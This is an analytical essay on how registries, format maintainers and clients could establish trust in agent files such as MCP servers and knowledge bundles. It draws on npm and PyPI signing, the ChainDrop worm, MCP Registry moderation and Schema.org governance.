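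Removal also works differently for certificates, because those from different CAs are interchangeable and a website that loses one can buy another. If clients stop trusting the association, its members cannot get the association's rates from a competitor. Removal would suit organisations that vouch for publishers better than it suits publishers, but agent files have few such organisations so far. Browsers could reject uncertified sites only because most sites had certificates, whereas a client that refused every unsigned bundle today would have almost nothing to read.

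### Who could enforce rules on agent files

The makers of the most prominent coding agents are the companies closest to the browser makers' position. They are Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex), Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (Copilot) and Google (Gemini CLI). Each can change its client's default behaviour, for instance by making it refuse a file whose digest does not match. The Plugin4Shell flaw affected all four products, so the same fix in each would have protected many users.

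Two of the four, Google and Microsoft, also run root programmes and have long experience of removing CAs. Google has the conflict of interest that European legislators complained about, because it maintains the Open Knowledge Format, sells a registry and is developing a client that reads files in that format.

They have much less power over publishers than a browser maker has over CAs. Every website needs to work in Chrome, so a CA that Chrome rejects can hardly sell a certificate to anyone. But a publisher that Claude Code rejects can still reach the users of dozens of other agents that support Agent Skills, including open-source ones that users can alter, and a company can write its own client for MCP.

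## What package registries and the MCP Registry check

A publisher that one client rejects can look for users elsewhere, but almost every publisher wants to appear in the registries where people and agents search. A registry can therefore run a check once for everyone who downloads from it. npm and PyPI, the JavaScript and Python registries, have long tried to do this, and the official MCP Registry relies on them for part of its security.

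### Six chances to intervene

| Stage | What a registry can do | Practice at npm and PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Decide who may publish | Anyone can open an account |
| Naming | Tie a name to an account | Only a project's own people can publish under its name |
| Scanning | Examine files for malware | Automated scans and reports from outside researchers |
| Freezing | Refuse to replace a published version | A changed file needs a new version number |
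| Removal | Stop distributing a file | Staff take down malicious packages |
| Warning | Tell people who already have the file | Public advisories, which users have to look up |

PyPI describes the naming rule as one of its key security promises: a user who trusts a project's owner can be sure that nobody else is changing the package. The rule doesn't help a user who has mistaken the owner for somebody else. For example, the developer of postmark-mcp legitimately owned that name on npm.

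Scanning can miss malware that researchers have already documented. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one such worm got past npm's scanning in four package releases in September. Malware that spreads less conspicuously can last for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who published eight malicious npm packages between August 2023 and the October 2026 report.

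### Why PyPI dropped PGP signatures

PyPI used to accept a PGP signature with each file. PGP is an old signing system in which people generate their own keys and usually publish them on public keyservers, and no certificate authority confirms who owns each key. In May 2023 PyPI began to ignore new signatures. Stufft (2023), a PyPI administrator, gives the reasons in *Removing PGP from PyPI*.

Over three years, publishers uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were not on any major keyserver, so recipients were unlikely to find them. Nearly half of the rest failed for other reasons, such as having expired or having no valid link to a name. Recipients could use only the remaining 36%, or about 385 keys, to identify who had signed. Even if publishers had made all 50,000 signatures with those keys, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files.

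Some Python developers thought PyPI was partly to blame for people avoiding its GPG signature feature. In the discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one of them said people had avoided it because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would remove it. OpenStack, a large open-source cloud project, had long published its signatures on its own site. Linux distributors use them to check that nobody has tampered with OpenStack's files on PyPI.

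PGP worked for a small group of specialists who knew whose key to expect and checked it. Most people who install a Python package don't know the developer or the developer's key, and a freight firm's agent looking for duty rates is in much the same position. PGP's failure at PyPI is a good reason to doubt that an optional signature field would be enough for agent files.

### Trusted publishing and Sigstore

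PyPI and npm now use a system in which developers don't have to look after a key at all. It relies on the fact that many projects build their releases automatically on a service such as GitHub, which can confirm which project a build belongs to. Before the first release, the maintainer tells the registry which GitHub repository and which workflow (a file of automated build instructions) may publish the package. Each release then goes through five steps:

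1. GitHub runs the workflow and gives it an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the repository and the workflow file.
2. The workflow sends the token to the registry. If the token matches the maintainer's settings, the registry accepts the upload. This is called trusted publishing.
3. The workflow generates a new pair of keys and sends its public key and an identity token to Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow and expires within minutes.
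4. The workflow signs an attestation, which contains the package's digest and details of the build, and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and the registry publishes the attestation alongside the package.

A recipient can check that the signature is valid, that the certificate names the expected repository and that the digest matches the downloaded file. The certificate will have expired by then, so the recipient relies on the log to confirm that the workflow signed while the certificate was still valid.

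Trusted publishing leaves no permanent password on a developer's computer for an attacker to steal, and Sigstore solves the problem of unknown keys by tying each signature to a repository that users can look up. But LWN, a news site on open-source software, points out that Sigstore makes everyone depend on a few central authorities, whereas PGP relies on a network of individuals.

The largest services have adopted the system, and LWN lists PyPI, npm and GitHub among them. Model Context Protocol's publishing instructions include checking the Sigstore signature on its publishing tool before running it. But packages can still be published without an attestation, and an attestation protects users only if their installer or someone else checks it for them.

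### Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's computer for npm publishing tokens, which work like passwords, and used them to release infected versions of the developer's own packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 packages. A second wave followed in November. GitHub withdrew npm's permanent tokens, limited how long new ones last and urged maintainers to move to trusted publishing.

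The next big worm, ChainDrop, used trusted publishing. *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (Antipov, 2026) ranks it as the largest attack on open-source code in 2026. According to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), it began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular data storage library. They added malicious files to the project's main branch and immediately made a release. The project's own build system then published the malicious version to npm with a valid attestation.

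A Russian news item, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), describes what happened on a computer that installed an infected package:

1. A script ran automatically before the installation and downloaded the worm.
2. The worm searched more than 140 file locations for passwords and tokens to npm, cloud services and other systems. On GitHub's build machines it also searched the computer's memory.
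3. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the packages that the token's owner maintained.
4. To stay on the computer, it added itself to the configuration files of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the code editor VS Code.

The last step matters for agent files because the worm hid in coding agents' configuration, and deleting the npm package would not have removed it from there.

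By that evening the worm had published 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, according to the same item. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory issued two days later, gives a lower count of over 1,300 versions. Both the advisory and Muncaster put the affected packages' combined downloads at two billion a month. That figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, and far fewer people must have installed an infected version.

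Security companies noticed the worm within hours because its activity was so conspicuous. Early detection helped less than it might have, because removing a package from npm does not secure the passwords it has already stolen. Muncaster reports that the security company Wiz advised affected organisations to rebuild their systems and replace every exposed credential.

### What the attestations proved

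A missing attestation can be a useful warning. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a widely used library for sending web requests, and StepSecurity says the missing attestation exposed them. A client could refuse a release that lacks an attestation if all the package's earlier releases had one, but this check would not have blocked ChainDrop's headline packages.

Their attestations were also true. As the software company Harness explains, they correctly identified the authorised build system that had produced the malicious releases. The attackers had changed the source code before the build began. According to Patch Day Alert, a security news site, an attestation shows only whether a particular build job produced a particular package. It doesn't show whether the maintainer intended the code that the job ran.

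The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that software developers greatly overestimate how much protection attestations provide. It cites a malicious package that reached OpenAI from the right publisher's account. OpenAI's build system was set to fetch the newest version automatically, with no minimum age for new releases. Waiting even a day before installing new releases would have protected many people from ChainDrop, because analyses were public by then, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

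Attestations are still useful because they force an attacker to go through the project's real build system, where requiring a second person to approve each release could stop the attack. They also leave evidence of which build to investigate. The trade association could similarly attest that its own system compiled the duty rates. That would expose an altered copy but not a rate that an employee had mistyped.

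### How the MCP Registry admits a server

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and its documentation still described it as one in November 2026. The registry stores only each server's `server.json` file. The program itself is on npm or a similar service, or runs on a remote server.

Suppose the customs broker owns example.com and wants to publish under `com.example/customs`, which begins with its domain in reverse order. Under the rules of Model Context Protocol, it can prove its right to the name in three steps:

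1. The broker generates a pair of keys and puts the public key in a DNS record for example.com.
2. Its publishing tool signs the current time with the private key.
3. The registry reads the DNS record and checks the signature. If it is valid, the broker may publish any name that begins with `com.example`.

The broker can also put the public key in a file on its website. A developer without a domain can log in with GitHub and publish under a name such as `io.github.alice/customs`. To publish under an organisation's name, the person logging in must now be an Owner of the organisation on GitHub. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's servers.

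Automated publishing can reopen this gap. According to Model Context Protocol, anyone with an organisation's publishing token can overwrite all of that organisation's servers, and by default anyone who can change the code in a repository can run a job that uses a token stored there. The strongest protection it recommends is to have a person approve every release. The ChainDrop attackers, who took over a maintainer's account and released immediately, would have needed that approval first.

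For packages, the registry also checks the link from the package back to its entry. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires an npm package to contain the name of its registry entry. If a stranger tries to list the broker's package as `io.github.stranger/customs`, the registry rejects the listing because the package contains `com.example/customs`. The stranger can still copy the code into a new package and list that. A user would then have to notice that the entry's name doesn't contain the broker's domain.

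For remote servers, the registry confirms that the publisher controls the name but not the server's address, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Several publishers can list the same address, and according to the documentation, readers should not take a shared address as a sign of common ownership or endorsement. Publishers can easily miss this. For example, the software vendor StackOne describes the address as proof in itself in its guide to getting listed.

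### Fixed listings and absent scans

A published listing can't be edited. If the broker wants to change the description or the address, Model Context Protocol requires it to publish a new version. Whether the code is fixed too depends on what the listing points to. npm doesn't allow anyone to replace the files of an existing version, so a listing that names version 1.0.0 of an npm package always leads to the same code. A remote server can change its behaviour at any time while its listing stays the same. For MCPB, a format for downloadable server programs, the publisher must supply a SHA-256 digest, but the registry leaves it to clients to check.

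The MCP Registry doesn't scan code either. It leaves scanning to the package registries "upstream" and to the marketplaces "downstream" that copy its listings, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. A server that exists only at a remote address has no package for npm or PyPI to check, and marketplaces don't have to scan it, so it may never be scanned. An ordinary package scan also might not look for instructions aimed at a model. Tadas Antanavicius, who led the work on the registry, told the security company Socket before the launch that the team was postponing code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until later versions.

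Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they leave up buggy servers and servers with security vulnerabilities.

It is less clear whether the MCP Registry's maintainers would remove a server for impersonation. The launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), includes impersonating a legitimate service among its examples of what users can report, and the registry's terms forbid publishers to imply a false affiliation. But the moderation policy doesn't list impersonation among the things the maintainers remove. A look-alike of the customs broker's server that worked properly and contained no malware might therefore stay listed, as the early versions of postmark-mcp could have.

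### One entry from publication to deletion

Suppose the broker publishes version 1.0.0 of its server as an npm package and the freight firm installs it. Three months later somebody discovers that the package sends copies of invoices to a stranger.

**Publication.** The registry checks the broker's DNS record and the name inside the npm package, then publishes the listing.

Marketplaces fetch new listings from the official MCP Registry, typically once an hour, and keep their own copies. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* lets them add ratings, download counts or the results of security scans. Clients are meant to search these marketplaces rather than the official registry.

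**Installation.** The firm chooses the server in a marketplace, and the firm's client saves the package name in its settings. From then on, the client can start the server without consulting any registry.

The person who found the problem reports it to npm, which hosts the code, and then opens a GitHub issue with a title that begins "Abuse report", following Model Context Protocol guidance.

To delete a listing, the registry's maintainers change its status to "deleted". According to the registry's code history on GitCode, the broker has also been able to do this since February 2026, and to add an explanation of up to 500 characters. The listing disappears from ordinary searches but remains in the database. Marketplaces that request recent changes still receive it, so they can detect the deletion.

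Model Context Protocol recommends that marketplaces keep each server's status up to date and says they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers. A marketplace that checks the status only once a week, or ignores it, continues to offer a server after it has been deleted.

None of these steps warns the freight firm. The official registry has no list of who installed the server, and its rules don't require marketplaces or clients to tell anyone. If npm has taken the package down, a new download will fail, but a copy already on the firm's computer will still run. A remote server would keep responding, because the deletion affects only its listing. mctx's *When a Server You Use Is Deleted*, a help page from a small hosting service, tells users to remove the server from their client's settings by hand, but users who haven't heard about the deletion won't know to do this.

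In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a member of the team behind NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, raised the problem of copies that update slowly. He pointed out that the registry and its marketplaces would share responsibility for keeping malicious servers out, and asked whether the registry would publish a log of deletions. A maintainer replied that npm, PyPI and others that host the code were mainly responsible for removing malicious code, but conceded that the registry needed some central way to manage removals and had no long-term staff to run one.

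The status field could support a better system with little extra work. At startup, a client could look up the status of each installed server, stop any marked as deleted in the registry, and show the user the explanation. The client's developers would have to decide what it should do when the registry doesn't respond, as browser developers do for checks on revoked certificates. The official registry doesn't guarantee availability.

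This kind of warning would also help with honest mistakes. The MCP Registry lists servers, not knowledge bundles, but suppose a registry of bundles worked the same way. If the association noticed after a week that its rate was wrong, it could mark the old version as deprecated and explain why. The firm's agent would learn of the correction only if its client checked the registry. Otherwise the agent could keep using the wrong rate from its saved copy for months, and most of the missing $80,000 could build up after the association had corrected its error.

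### Thin and curated registries

By design, the MCP Registry only confirms names and stores listings, leaving judgements about quality to others. The strongest practical argument for this is the time that reviews would take. At one hour per server, reviewing each of the more than 21,000 servers that Kraishan collected just once would take a full-time employee about twelve years, and many servers would have changed by the end. The group that runs the registry has four active members, from four different companies, and meets for half an hour each week, according to Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* from April 2026.

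Neutrality is another reason, because Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft back the registry and also make products that use MCP. A central reviewer drawn from these companies would often be judging a competitor's server. The charter rules out ranking servers or choosing between them on users' behalf. The founders also argued in the launch announcement that users' needs differ. A bank can build a private registry that applies strict rules to the listings, while a marketplace for hobbyists can show all of them. New developers can publish without anyone's permission.

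A curated registry gives users an opinion about a tool's content, which a name check can't. Anthropic reviews the servers, skills and plugins in its directories for safety, security and compatibility, both when a developer submits them and afterwards. A reviewer might spot a script that uploads passwords, or at least ask why a customs tool needs access to email. Such a review is probably more useful to a small firm with no security staff than proof that the tool came from an unfamiliar domain.

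Curation has weaknesses too. The company reviewing the tools also decides how easily its customers can find competitors' products. A file can change after the review, as the fake Paperclip skills did, so an old badge may lead people to trust a file that no longer deserves it. A registry that promises to check content may also face stronger legal claims when it misses something, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

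The MCP design puts curated marketplaces on top of a thin central list to get both benefits. I think this is sensible for scanning and ranking, where marketplaces can reasonably apply different standards and users can choose between them. Removal is different because nobody benefits when some marketplaces still offer known malware. If each marketplace may ignore a deletion, it protects only the users of the careful ones. Passing on a deletion also takes far less work than reviewing thousands of servers.

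The registry's maintainers have limited means of making marketplaces remove deleted servers promptly. Under the registry's terms of service (Model Context Protocol, 2025), publishers place their listings in the public domain, so the maintainers can't make prompt removal a condition of copying them. But the same terms restrict the use of the name "Official MCP Registry". The maintainers could require any marketplace that advertises its data as coming from the official registry to remove deleted servers within a fixed time and warn the users who installed them.

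## Who maintains the formats and what they can require

Anyone may copy an open specification and build on it, so the people who maintain a format can withhold little from those who use it. The maintainers of the Official MCP Registry are in a similar position, and that name is one of the few things they can withhold. A format's maintainers decide what a valid file contains, but they depend on others to reject invalid ones. Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web pages to machines, has worked this way for fifteen years. As with agent files, strangers write the descriptions, and software often uses them before anyone has checked them.

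### Schema.org and its owners

Schema.org provides labels, called markup, that site owners can add to a web page so that search engines can identify details such as a recipe's dish, cooking time and ratings, and show them in their results. Before 2011, search engines recommended different vocabularies. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth's *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* reports that most site owners therefore added no markup, and that those who did often made mistakes. In 2011, Bing, Google and Yahoo launched schema.org as a single vocabulary, and the Russian search engine Yandex joined them a few months later.

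By 2015, 31.3% of pages in the founders' sample of 10 billion carried Schema.org markup, up from 22% a year earlier. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) introduced monthly figures from Google's index. PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first release, twelve types of label, including Organization and Person, each appeared on more than 10 million domains. About half of the 958 types appeared on fewer than 1,000.

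Site owners added schema.org markup because search engines gave pages that had it a more prominent listing. A Yandex employee who posts as chaals wrote in 2014 that schema.org would never have spread so far if search engines had not planned to use it. The markup was also easy to add, because the founders left the hard work of interpreting messy entries to the few companies that read it. Website software such as WordPress now writes much of it automatically. Many owners have probably never looked at the markup on their own pages, so its wide adoption is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

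Schema.org's founders say the sponsoring companies made most decisions privately in the first year. The companies later moved the discussion to GitHub and to public forums at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. From April 2015, a W3C community group open to anyone who signed its contributor agreement prepared changes, and a small steering group approved each release. According to *About Schema.org*, the steering group consisted of people from the four search companies, a W3C representative and a few individual contributors.

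W3C's involvement made schema.org look more independent than it was. The blog Story Needle points out that a Google employee proposed the community group and soon became its chair. *Relationship between CG and Schema.org* (2016), which the group last revised on 30 October 2026, now states that Google runs schema.org directly, as it does Chromium and Android. Google's ultimate control comes from owning the domain name schema.org.

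### False markup

Schema.org does not check whether markup is true. A restaurant can mark up fake five-star reviews of itself, and the markup will still be valid. Each search engine handles such abuse under its own rules.

Google's *General structured data guidelines* forbid fake reviews, impersonation and markup for content that visitors to the page cannot see. Google acknowledges that automated tools can't easily test for these violations. If it finds one, it can take a "manual action", which removes the page's enhanced listing but does not affect its ranking.

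The rule about visible content lets Google catch some false markup without knowing the truth. If the markup gives a price of $10 and the page shows $15, at least one must be wrong. An OKF bundle often has no separate page for people to read, so a client has nothing to compare it with.

The penalty matters to site owners because they added the markup to get the enhanced listing. But it applies only on Google, so the false markup stays on the page, and an agent that reads the page directly gets no warning. A similar penalty would also have little effect on a publisher of duty rates, who has no special listing for a client to take away.

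### ClaimReview

Most markup describes the page that carries it. ClaimReview, which a small group including the Washington Post's fact-checker Glenn Kessler developed in 2015, states whether somebody else's claim is true. If a trade magazine had noticed the wrong duty rate in the customs case, it could have published an article with this markup:

```json
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "ClaimReview",
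  "url": "https://customsnews.example/bicycle-frames",
  "claimReviewed": "The import duty on bicycle frames is 2.5%",
  "author": { "@type": "Organization", "name": "Customs News" },
  "reviewRating": {
    "@type": "Rating",
    "ratingValue": 1,
    "bestRating": 5,
    "worstRating": 1,
    "alternateName": "False"
  }
}
```

Google could then show the claim and the verdict, "False", with the article in its search results. It did not do this for everyone who used the markup. When Google extended the feature worldwide, it admitted only publishers that its algorithm judged to be authoritative. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* sets out further conditions:

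- The site must have several pages with the markup.
- It must have a corrections policy or a way for readers to report errors.
- Each article must attribute the claim to a traceable source outside the site.
- The analysis must cite primary sources.
- Campaigns, political parties and elected officials are not eligible.

These conditions concern how a fact-checker works, so a careful organisation can meet all of them and still reach the wrong verdict, just as the trade association makes an honest mistake in variant B. The conditions are still much stricter than the rules for OKF's `verified` field, where anyone can type a reviewer's name.

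Fact-checkers used ClaimReview on a large scale. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute that runs an international network of fact-checkers, counts more than 250,000 tagged articles. Google estimated in 2019 that people saw the results about 4 billion times a year. But the number of publishers was small, with the markup on between 1,000 and 10,000 domains, according to PPC Land.

On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop supporting ClaimReview and six other kinds of markup in Search, including the one for vehicle listings. It said they were not commonly used and no longer gave users significant additional value. A spokesperson told Poynter that the change affected a very small percentage of results and that tests had shown no effect on traffic to the fact-checkers' pages. A very small percentage can still account for the large number of views, because Google handles billions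 of searches a day.

Fact-checkers say that Google neither consulted nor warned them. *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports that people in the EU alone saw fact checks over 120 million times in a six-month period in 2024. Full Fact, which had received Google funding, later surveyed how its own articles appeared in search results and found that in 10–15% of searches Google displayed the article in a way that suggested the opposite verdict. The survey was small and Full Fact has an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible because a short extract from an article about a false claim may repeat the claim without the verdict.

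The format still exists, and any search engine or agent may read it. Some fact-checkers already use it to supply chatbots. But fact-checkers had done much of the work in return for visibility on Google, and Google could end that arrangement just by announcing it in a blog post. A publisher who pays staff to check duty rates and complete OKF's `verified` field takes a similar risk, because Google controls both the format and the main service that reads it.

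### MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 and in July 2025 introduced formal rules for governing it. Under these rules, maintainers are responsible for particular parts of the project, such as the software development kits or the documentation. Core Maintainers set the overall direction and can overrule maintainers. Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers and can veto any decision.

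Suppose the customs broker wanted every tool entry to include a signature. Model Context Protocol (2025) and the current rules describe the route such a proposal would take:

1. The broker writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) and posts it on GitHub.
2. A maintainer agrees to sponsor it.
3. The broker and the sponsor revise it in response to public comments.
4. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, discuss it and vote.
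5. If the Lead Maintainers don't veto it, the change goes into a later version of the specification.

Anyone can start this process, and the maintainers must record their decisions and supporting discussions. Seats belong to individuals, so an engineer who changes jobs keeps the seat, but both current Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Delimarsky had been promoted and that Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services had become a Core Maintainer. Another Core Maintainer, Nick Cooper, works for OpenAI.

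Changing this structure would be difficult without the Lead Maintainers' agreement. According to Model Context Protocol, only they can propose an amendment to the rules. It then needs approval from two thirds of the Core Maintainers and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company under which MCP is organised.

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists eight Platinum members, the highest tier: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Model Context Protocol explained the division of work at the time:

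| The foundation's board decides | Each project decides |
|---|---|
| Strategic investments and budget | Technical direction |
| Recruitment of members | Day-to-day operations |
| Approval of new projects | In MCP's case, who its maintainers are |

According to the same announcement, little would change for MCP. Under this arrangement, the foundation can pay for security work on the protocol but cannot order the maintainers to add a signature.

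The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) influences formats most directly by deciding which projects to admit. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a Technical Committee, with one seat for each Platinum member, that sets the requirements for new projects. The committee could refuse any format that had no standard way to sign a file. Several projects have joined since, including A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, in August. *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (Axios, 2026) reports that A2A came from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation. The AAIF has also added a trial phase for young projects, arguing that good governance is harder to add later. Signatures, too, are harder to introduce once many unsigned files are in use.

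### OKF and AI Catalog

The Open Knowledge Format has no foundation and no published voting rules comparable to MCP's. Google Cloud keeps the specification in its own GitHub repository, where outsiders can propose changes. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* reports that in October the open proposals included one for typed links between concepts and one for an authoritative website about the format. Google had also closed a contributor's proposal for a conformance validator without adopting it.

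Single-company control allows the format to change quickly. Version 0.2, with its fields for sources and reviewers, appeared six weeks after the first version. The specification's open licence gives users some protection, because anyone unhappy with Google's decisions can publish a modified version, though that version is of little use if Google's catalogue doesn't read it.

AI Catalog, the listing format on which Agentic Resource Discovery builds, comes from a Linux Foundation working group. Jones (2026), in *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability*, says that the group includes people from MCP, A2A and other protocols. A catalogue entry points to each agent file in its existing format, with an optional trust manifest beside it. The group decided against a universal format for all agent files because every community would have to agree on its contents.

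This design lets the group improve its signatures without waiting for the maintainers of MCP or OKF. It also limits what the group can require. Even if the group made the trust manifest compulsory, publishers could still distribute the same bundle or skill without a catalogue entry.

### Work at the IETF, W3C and NIST

Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so the Agentic Resource Discovery drafts have no official standing until IETF participants review and approve them, which often takes years. A separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for automated programs to sign their requests so that a website can tell whose program is visiting.

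One W3C community group is developing WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent. Another is working on how agents discover and identify one another. Community groups can't issue W3C's formal standards, as *Relationship between CG and Schema.org* explains, so the W3C name on either project does not yet mean that W3C endorses it.

NIST, the US standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards. That month it also asked for comments on how organisations should identify their agents and control what they may do. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary, but public bodies can make it a condition of their contracts.

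Most of this work concerns the identity of agents, which is also the focus of the foundation's own identity and trust group. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* describes the group's subject as portable identity for agents and the way permissions pass between them. Such standards could help the customs authority confirm that an agent represents the freight firm, but they would not help the agent determine who published the duty rates.

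| Format | Who decides what it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schema.org | Google | In use on millions of sites |
| MCP | Core and Lead Maintainers | Hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation |
| OKF | Google Cloud | In Google's own repository, with no independent body |
| AI Catalog | Linux Foundation working group | In development |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | Its backers | Drafts before the IETF |

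### Five powers of a maintainer

The simplest thing a format's maintainer can do is make a field mandatory, as Google Cloud did with OKF's `type`. A mandatory field does little to establish authenticity unless software can check what the publisher enters. For ClaimReview, Google requires a `url` field whose domain matches that of the page with the markup, which software can check automatically. If OKF required a reviewer's name, a client could confirm only that the field was filled in.

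Maintainers can also publish conformance tests. MCP's maintainers use a public set of tests to sort the protocol's software kits into three tiers. Developers build these kits into their programs. The kit for the programming language PHP was still in the lowest tier, "experimental", after an audit in August 2026. According to the MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, it passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of the 50 client tests, mostly because of how it handles logins. The second tier requires a pass rate of 80%. Developers may still use the kit, but they can see from its tier what to expect.

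Until recently, the tests often lagged behind the specification. Model Context Protocol describes a proposal that requires a test before finalising any change to the protocol's observable behaviour. This method would work well for authenticity. A test could offer a client a file whose digest doesn't match and check whether the client refuses it, which would have exposed the Plugin4Shell flaw.

A third power is to license a certification mark, a name or logo that others may use only if they meet a standard. Vendors of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, must pass its conformance tests before they may call a product "Certified Kubernetes". The Agentic AI Foundation's first MCP certification is for people. The foundation's *Introducing the MCPA* describes a two-hour multiple-choice exam on the protocol, including its security. A mark for clients that refuse altered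 files would be more useful to a freight firm, which can't easily examine the software. A mark for accurate files would take far more work, because somebody would have to check each new version.

Maintainers who run a registry can impose conditions on everyone who wants a listing. The MCP Registry requires publishers to prove that they control their names, although the protocol lets clients connect to unlisted servers.

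The last power, excluding somebody, is weak in open formats. MCP's maintainers can move a software kit to a lower tier, but MCP's licence lets anyone write a client, even a careless one. Google could exclude political parties from its fact-check feature because it controlled the search results, and browser makers could exclude certificate authorities for a similar reason. Exclusion by the maintainer of an agent format would have little effect unless the makers of the main clients acted together.

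### Whether neutral governance makes files trustworthy

Supporters of the Agentic AI Foundation expect neutral governance to build trust. In the foundation's founding announcement, an Amazon executive said developers could invest in MCP with confidence because it would stay open and interoperable. This is a sensible reason to prefer a foundation to a single company, because a company that builds its products on MCP needs to know that a competitor won't change the rules to its own advantage.

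There is little evidence that neutral governance makes the files themselves more trustworthy. Eight months after MCP's transfer to the foundation, Kraishan found that neither the registry nor clients could distinguish a server's routine change of address from a takeover. This doesn't prove that foundations are ineffective, since the protocol's technical rules were deliberately left unchanged in the transfer. But OKF, which is governed by a single company, has more detailed fields for sources and reviewers than MCP does.

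Schema.org is another reason for doubt. It had public discussions, a W3C community group and several competing sponsors, but none of this led anyone to verify markup. The community group also couldn't keep ClaimReview in Google's results, because Google didn't need the group's permission to change its search page.

Neutral governance could still help by persuading competitors to adopt the same check. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, credits its neutral structure for MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display an interactive page inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and their products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it. The extension appeared seven weeks after the foundation began, so the companies had probably started the work earlier. Still, they showed that rivals can agree on a common feature and add it to their clients quickly. A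 shared rule for refusing altered files would need the same cooperation.

The foundation is also not entirely neutral. Its eight Platinum members, all of which sell technology or data, pay for their seats on the Technical Committee. Gold members, which include banks, have a representative on the board. A small trade association can comment on a proposal but cannot vote on it, even though the resulting rule might require the association to sign its files.

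### The cost of compulsory rules

Many developers would object that compulsory signatures would slow a format's adoption. The founders of schema.org had good evidence for this view. They compared schema.org with linked data, a stricter method in which publishers give everything they describe a unique web address and follow complex rules for connecting it to other people's data. Guha and colleagues found that linked data was often of very high quality but had hardly spread beyond organisations with professional information managers. Schema.org required less of publishers and reached millions of sites.

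Compulsory rules can also favour large companies. A bank already has security staff who can manage signing keys, while a volunteer who maintains a useful skill may give up rather than take on that work. The problem gets worse if clients require evidence of good practice as well as a signature. Many small publishers could not afford an outside audit such as SOC 2, and a rule that admits only "authoritative" sources, as Google's did for fact-checkers, tends to exclude newcomers.

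When there are many publishers and few readers, the founders recommend putting the complexity on the smaller group. A handful of companies make the main agent clients, and a few services host most skills and packages. So maintainers could require every client to check a signature if there is one, without adding work for publishers. Hosting services could sign files automatically, much as WordPress generates markup. Website certificates followed a similar path after 2015, when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free.

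MCP's maintainers have shown that they can impose demanding changes. Their release of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, a feature many remote servers had relied on, and the foundation called it the largest change since the protocol's launch. Use of MCP rose sharply that summer. The comparison with requiring signatures is imperfect, because removing sessions made large services easier to run and so benefited the operators who had to do the work, whereas a signature mainly benefits whoever receives the file.

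An attacker can delete a signature, so maintainers would also have to require clients to remember which publishers sign their files and to refuse unsigned files from those publishers. A hobbyist who had never signed anything could keep publishing without signatures.

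## What the receiving agent and its deployer can check

Signature rules protect the freight firm only if its client software applies them. The software can check the bundle of duty rates at several points between download and payment. As the deployer, the firm can decide how strict many of these checks are.

### Checks before the model reads the file

After the download, the client can verify the association's signature. This takes a fraction of a second and stops variant A, the altered registry copy, if the client already has the right key. The client also needs a rule for unsigned files, because an attacker can delete the signature.

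Pinning works even if the publisher signs nothing. The firm approves one version of a file, and the client stores that version's digest and refuses any file with a different one. The client's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "file": "https://trade.example/duty-2026.zip",
  "approved_digest": "sha256:9f86d081...",
  "approved_by": "customs desk",
  "approved_on": "2026-07-02"
}
```

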